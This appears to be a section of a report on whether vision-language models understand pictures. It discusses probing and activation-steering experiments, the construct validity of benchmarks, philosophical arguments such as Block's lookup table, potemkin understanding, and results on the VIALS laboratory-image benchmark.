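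*Mirage Probes* also proposes that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there, and removing clues from the benchmark's wording would not prevent this. The main evidence is that the probes usually did best on VQA-RAD, where the question text gives little help. On average, Ovis gave the correct answer a slightly lower probability after reading a VQA-RAD question than after reading only "What is the answer?", while MMMU-Pro questions raised the probability. These results fit the proposal, but differences between benchmarks cannot establish that a model has formed a representation of a missing picture.

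### Changing an activation to see whether the answer changes

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made pictures that contradict common knowledge about objects' colours and sizes, such as a blue strawberry or a fly larger than a strawberry. Their dataset has 2,904 pictures, half of them ordinary. They asked three models with 7 billion parameters questions that require the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and questions that require general knowledge ("What color are most strawberries?").

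| Model | "This", altered picture: colour / size | "Most", ordinary picture: colour / size | "Most", altered picture: colour / size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% / 82.2% | 84.2% / 89.5% | 37.9% / 32.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.7% / 94.0% | 87.1% / 96.6% | 47.5% / 23.2% |

The third model, Janus Pro, behaved similarly on colours. The models named the colours of altered objects nearly as accurately as those of ordinary ones. Their typical mistake was to let the picture override their general knowledge even when the question asked for that knowledge, which is the opposite of the mistake the stochastic parrot critique predicts.

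Golovanevsky and colleagues then built a steering vector, which they could add to a model's activations to push it towards one kind of answer. For each altered picture, they recorded the activation h at the last token of both questions and averaged the difference:

s = average of (h for "this" − h for "most")

Adding the vector s at several middle-to-late layers should make the model answer from the picture, and subtracting it should make the model answer from general knowledge. Golovanevsky and colleagues tried this only on questions that the model had got wrong. Adding s changed 92.5% of the colour answers and 74.6% of the size answers to match the picture. Subtracting it restored the usual colour in 53% of cases and the usual size in 42%. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers report the layers that worked best and describe averaging over the dataset's own pictures.

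The success with colours is still informative because the same vector has to work for a blue strawberry and an object of any other colour, so it cannot supply the right colour itself. The colour must come from the model's processing of each picture, and the vector changes whether the model reports it.

Counting gives a very different result. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 pairs of pictures, each pairing an ordinary picture with one altered by Vo and colleagues, such as an ostrich with three legs. The model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

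However, the model's middle layers often encoded the right number. In 49.8% of the cases in which the model gave the usual count, a probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. For a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the figure was 62.5%.

To test whether the smaller model used this information, Zhou and colleagues ran it on an ordinary picture and replaced its activation at the last token of the prompt with the one from the altered picture. They measured the change in the log odds of the true count against the usual one. Replacements in the early and middle layers had little effect. The change rose from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 and reached 0.301 at the last layer. A replacement at the last layer has the same effect on the answer as showing the model the altered picture, so 0.301 is the average effect of the whole alteration, which multiplies the odds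 of the true count by only about 1.35.

The small effect in the middle layers suggests that the model did not use the count the probe had found there. But the replacement affected only one position. Later layers could still draw on the vectors of the ordinary picture and may have used them to overwrite the new information.

### What would count as understanding or parroting

Internal evidence can show whether a state that represents the picture produces the answer, but not whether the model means anything by it.

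For a question about legs, the best evidence of understanding would be an internal state that tracks the number of legs across many animals, including unusual ones. Changing this state from four to five should make the model answer "five" and say that the number of legs is odd, without changing its answer about the animal's colour. An intervention that only made the word "five" more probable would change the first answer but not the one about odd or even. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses a similar design with flags. It replaces Qwen3-VL-8B's representation of one country with that of another, then asks a direct question and one that requires a further step.

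If a model were parroting, changing the internal states that carry information about the picture would leave its answer the same, while changing the words of the question would alter it. Zhou and colleagues' results for leg counts come close to this pattern, and Golovanevsky and colleagues' results for colours contradict it. A model can therefore answer one kind of question from the picture and another from memory, even when it has strong expectations about both. When a probe finds the right count in the model's internal states but the model still gives the usual one, the model has learned more about pictures than its answer suggests, but this does not make the answer any better grounded in the picture.

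Adding a large vector to a model's activations can put the model in a state that no real input would produce. Even if the intervention succeeds, it may show only that the state *can* control the answer. Replacing an activation with one from another real picture reduces this risk, but it can still create an unnatural combination of states.

Nearly all this work covers open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, because outside researchers cannot read or change the activations of the leading commercial models. The gap between an encoder and the complete model may be smaller in the commercial models, since further training closed it in *Sophon*. Commercial developers could run the same experiments on their own models and publish the results.

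## What benchmark accuracy can show about understanding

Claims about what the leading commercial models understand currently rest mainly on benchmark scores. A score can support such a claim only if the benchmark measures what its name suggests.

### Construct validity

Psychologists call this property construct validity. A construct is a quality that nobody can measure directly, such as a person's anxiety or a model's visual understanding. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the construct. A counting test has little construct validity if a program can do well by always answering "2".

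*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compared benchmarks of general ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, another for things found on walls, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper's main examples were ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tasks that its creators presented as a test of general language understanding. The paper argued that designers of such benchmarks mostly chose tasks for which data were easy to get, whereas a real test of a general ability would use tasks selected systematically or from a theory of that ability.

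"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" concludes that no dataset can adequately measure a general ability. The fact that a dataset includes only a selection of tasks doesn't prove this, since a pollster can learn about a whole country from 1,000 people. But the pollster knows who lives in the country, whereas no one has a list of the tasks that make up visual understanding.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark measured, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper presents no evidence of validity, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when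 it cites these findings and calls many benchmarks largely useless. The ratings also involved judgement, and two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52).

One way to check a benchmark's validity is to compare it with other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard criteria. A benchmark's scores should correlate with scores on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Convergence alone is weak evidence, because two counting benchmarks built from the same templates may reward the same shortcut. A blind test checks discriminant validity, since a program that receives only text should not score high on a test of vision.

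### How a score and an ability come apart

A score can misrepresent an ability for several separate reasons, each of which needs its own check.

| Source of error | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The model earns points by guessing | Correct for chance level or ask open-ended questions |
| Contamination | The model recalls answers from training | Use private or newly made questions |
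| Shortcuts | A spurious correlation gives away the answer | Break the correlation and test again |
| Format | The way of asking or answering helps or hinders the model | Ask the same thing in several formats |
| Narrow sampling | The questions cover an unrepresentative part of the ability | Define the range of tasks and sample from all of it |

Guessing, contamination and shortcuts usually make a score too high, while format and sampling can distort it in either direction. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example of narrow sampling. Because it bans calculators, its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is little evidence that a model can solve problems with larger numbers. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 21% use structured formats such as JSON, which are themselves difficult for some models.

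### Whether reliable success is enough

Philosophers disagree about whether answering every question correctly would show that a model understands, even if an experimenter had eliminated all these errors.

In a 1981 paper, Ned Block argued that the process behind the answers also matters. He imagined a program that stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. After each message from a judge, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and copies the next line. The program would pass any hour-long conversational test, but Block considered it no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they chose the conversations.

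A version of Block's program for vision would store an answer for every possible combination of picture and question. It would pass every behavioural test, including those with altered pictures, because a dog with five legs would have its own entry. But no real model can work this way, since even a black-and-white grid of 10 by 10 squares has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns, far more than any computer could store. Block needed the program to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing against the idea that intelligence consists of behaviour alone. A real model that succeeds on new pictures must be using a more compact rule, and experiments can help show whether that rule is a shortcut.

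On the opposing view, understanding is just reliable success across varied and novel cases. People credit each other with understanding without examining each other's brains, and a requirement that never affects behaviour seems unnecessary. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) makes a related argument about linguistic ability. It objects that critics judge models by standards from their own theories, such as grounded meaning, and that these standards hinder useful analysis. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework based on questions, answers and explanations, which can all vary with the kind of understanding being considered.

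In practice, the two camps need much of the same evidence. No one can test every case, so anyone who equates understanding with reliable success needs a reason to expect success in untested cases. Knowing that the model uses a general method is one of the best reasons. The camps disagree mainly about systems like Block's, which behave perfectly but use the wrong process.

A third position is that there are several kinds of understanding. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer surveyed the arguments on both sides in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022). According to *Understanding Understanding*, they concluded that researchers need to define "different modes of understanding", and that a machine's mode may differ from a person's. This view could describe a model that reads colours from pictures but answers questions about legs from memory. But any mixture of successes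 and failures could then count as its own mode, so a useful description of a mode should predict which new tasks the model will fail.

### Why failure does not prove inability

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it can do under ideal conditions. A student's test score can overstate their competence if they cheat, or understate it if they panic. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits Chaz Firestone with applying this distinction to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. Firestone argued that giving people and machines a task in different ways can hide what either can do.

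Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers studying language models apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction. They readily doubt that a success shows competence, but seldom doubt that a failure shows its absence. Millière and Rathkopf call this second mistake auxiliary oversight, and they describe three kinds of obstacle that can cause a competent model to fail:

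- **Extra demands of the task.** Researchers can ask a model which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They can also compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences, which often reveals more grammatical knowledge.
- **Too little computation.** Many models fail a problem when they have to answer at once but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps.
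- **Interference.** Small networks trained on a form of addition learned a general method, but memorised answers continued to disrupt it until later in training.

Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people who had received instructions and practice outperformed language models. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

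Millière and Rathkopf also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method unlike the human one cannot be real competence. A network that had learned a general way to add would be competent at addition even if no person adds that way, but a table of memorised sums would not, because it could not handle new ones. This objection does not apply to Block's table, which has no gaps. In an example from vision, experiments in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) indicated that a network may not need feedback mechanisms for certain visual reasoning tasks, although other researchers had suggested that these tasks require them.

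This defence risks excusing any failure. To show that an obstacle hid a model's competence, an experimenter should remove the obstacle without supplying part of the answer, then see whether the model succeeds. A dispute about analogies shows how hard this can be. Some models could continue letter patterns in the normal alphabet but did much worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Whether counting is a separate obstacle depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

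A model's use of a shortcut does not by itself rule out understanding, because people take shortcuts too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people overlook typing errors in predictable sentences, although it considers the effect of predictability on models too large to be compatible with robust understanding. A fair comparison of models and people therefore needs human results under the same conditions.

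### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam designed for people is valid for a machine only if the machine misunderstands things in the ways people do. An exam can test people's understanding of a concept with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways, and the questions are chosen to expose those misunderstandings.

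In their notation, X is the set of all examples and statements relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function f that labels each of them valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone S is a minimal set of items for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every keystone item correctly must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers those items correctly but its interpretation of the concept differs from the correct one, f*, on other items. The term comes from the fake villages of Russian legend.

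A haiku is a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose that people who misunderstand it either think the pattern is 5-8-5 or accept any three lines. Asking whether a particular 5-8-5 poem is a haiku exposes both mistakes, so this one question is a keystone. A model could correctly reject that poem but accept a 5-7-6 poem, a combination of answers that no person in the example would give.

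Mancoridis and colleagues say that keystones are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. A weaker condition would be enough, since models can misunderstand a concept in entirely new ways as long as the exam catches those too. The argument therefore requires exams designed around the mistakes models make, and doesn't imply that a model has to think like a person.

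To measure how common potemkins are, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They used definitions as keystones, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, produce their own and edit others. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that did not follow it, and then recognised that the words did not rhyme.

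The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model fails after defining the concept correctly. It averaged 0.55 for classification and 0.40 each for producing and editing examples. For classification, the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The models therefore got about 27% of those questions wrong. That is poor for someone who can define the concept, but better than one would expect from a program that had only memorised definitions.

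Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the failures partly to incoherence. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately to classify what it had produced. The classification contradicted the original output in 32% of cases for GPT-4o but only 2% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks, so incoherence is unlikely to be the main reason for its errors. It may have applied a consistent but mistaken interpretation, or its answers may have differed from labels that were themselves debatable. For example, some of the psychology questions asked whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular bias.

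The researchers also had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The models' grades contradicted their own answers about 31% of the time. The paper doubles this rate to 0.62 and calls the result a lower bound on the potemkin rate, but it is a lower bound only if every contradiction shows a misunderstanding of the concept. In the paper's example, Claude correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejects its own answer. Someone who understands cousins could make the same mistake by losing count of the generations.

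A weakness of the framework is that it doesn't distinguish competence from performance. It treats an interpretation as a fixed function, so a single wrong answer shows that f differs from f*. By that standard, a poet who once miscounts the syllables in a haiku doesn't understand haiku.

Mancoridis and colleagues also did not give the tasks to people, so the study has no human error rate. They give examples of mistakes that they believe no person who understood the concept would make. Many students can probably define a Nash equilibrium without being able to find one. The researchers anticipated part of this objection and added correctly classified examples to the keystone, which only modestly improved their predictions. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right, and a model with 90% accuracy would do that only about 35% of the time.

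*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) shows why human results matter. It altered definitions of technical terms and found 69 faulty definitions that every model accepted. In 62 of these, the fault was structural, such as a missing part. The paper acknowledges that people would also find some of these faults hard to spot. One Claude model approved a definition while restating the missing part in its reasoning. This error was apparently an oversight, like a reader missing a typo, and not a gap in the model's knowledge of the concept.

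*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) accepts the observations but disputes the word "illusion". In people, the abilities to explain a task, perform it and find mistakes in it usually go together. The paper suggests that a model may have these abilities without the same coordination between them, and so have a different kind of understanding. On either interpretation, a good explanation is weaker evidence of practical ability in a model than in a person, so experimenters have to test explanation and performance separately.

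*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) subtracts a model's accuracy at predicting or evaluating people's behaviour from its accuracy at identifying their beliefs, emotions and intentions. It also reports both accuracies, because a gap of zero could mean that the model is equally good or equally bad at both tasks. A positive gap does not necessarily mean that the model fails to apply what it identified, since predicting behaviour also requires other knowledge.

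### A score of 64% on scientific images

VIALS, a benchmark of images from biology laboratories, shows how much the meaning of a score depends on the test conditions. For *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) had working scientists write 161 open-ended questions about images such as gels, cell counts and maps of DNA. At least one other expert answered each question independently. The paper describes the tasks as straightforward for specialists but gives no human score for comparison.

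In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reported results for newer models, which could run code and inspect the images with tools. Each model tried every task three times and got credit only if it was right all three times. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 tasks, or 64%, and GPT-6 Astra got 101. The standard error of the top score is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 161) ≈ 0.038

or about 4 percentage points, so a lead of two tasks says very little about which model is better.

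Consistency made a larger difference. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Astra solved 63% every time and Kimi only 45%. Kimi's result changed between runs on about 30% of the tasks, compared with 12% for Astra. The strict rule makes sense for a laboratory, which needs answers it can rely on. Tasks that a model solves only sometimes also help in judging its competence, because a correct answer to an open-ended question is seldom luck. Consistency alone is not evidence of understanding, since a program that gives the same answer to every question is also consistent.

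The models reached their answers in very different ways. One task was to estimate a protein's molecular weight from the position of a faint spot on a gel. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture, looked at it and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the positions of the reference bands in pixels and calculated the weight correctly. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and drew guide lines, but apparently measured the printed label instead of the spot.

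The 64% is therefore the score of a model with its tools. Lau and colleagues had compared earlier models with and without tools, averaging accuracy over three runs. With tools, Claude Opus 5 rose from 24.4% to 65.8%, and Kimi K3 from 20.9% to 64.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 26.5% to either 40.4% or 49.1%, depending on the software that connected it to the tools.

Lau and colleagues infer that these models had much of the scientific knowledge they needed but could not apply it by looking at the image directly. They call this a perception gap and attribute the remaining errors to an interpretation gap. However, the models also used 10 to 432 times as many tokens with tools, so longer reasoning may explain some of the improvement. Some errors without tools were also unrelated to perception. When asked which features on a DNA map were at least 600 units long, GLM-4.6V relied on the typical length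 of one feature instead of measuring it.

Poor vision excuses a model's low score only if the test is meant to measure something else, such as knowledge of how to interpret a gel. The score with tools is then the better measure. For a test of vision, the score without tools is better, because the tools do part of the work being tested.

VIALS-AA also covers models without native vision, which cannot take a picture as input and must use tools to analyze it. Such a model can use code to get the brightness of each pixel or the positions of the dark bands in a gel image. Its answer would still depend on the picture, since a different gel would produce different numbers. A correct answer obtained this way is more than a recombination of familiar phrases, but it also shows that the task can be done without seeing.

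To measure seeing, an experimenter could give one model the same tasks under three conditions: with the original picture only, with enlargements but no code, and with code but no view of the picture. If enlargements alone brought most of the improvement, the model's main problem would be resolution. If code worked equally well when the model couldn't view the picture, the score would mostly reflect skill at measurement.
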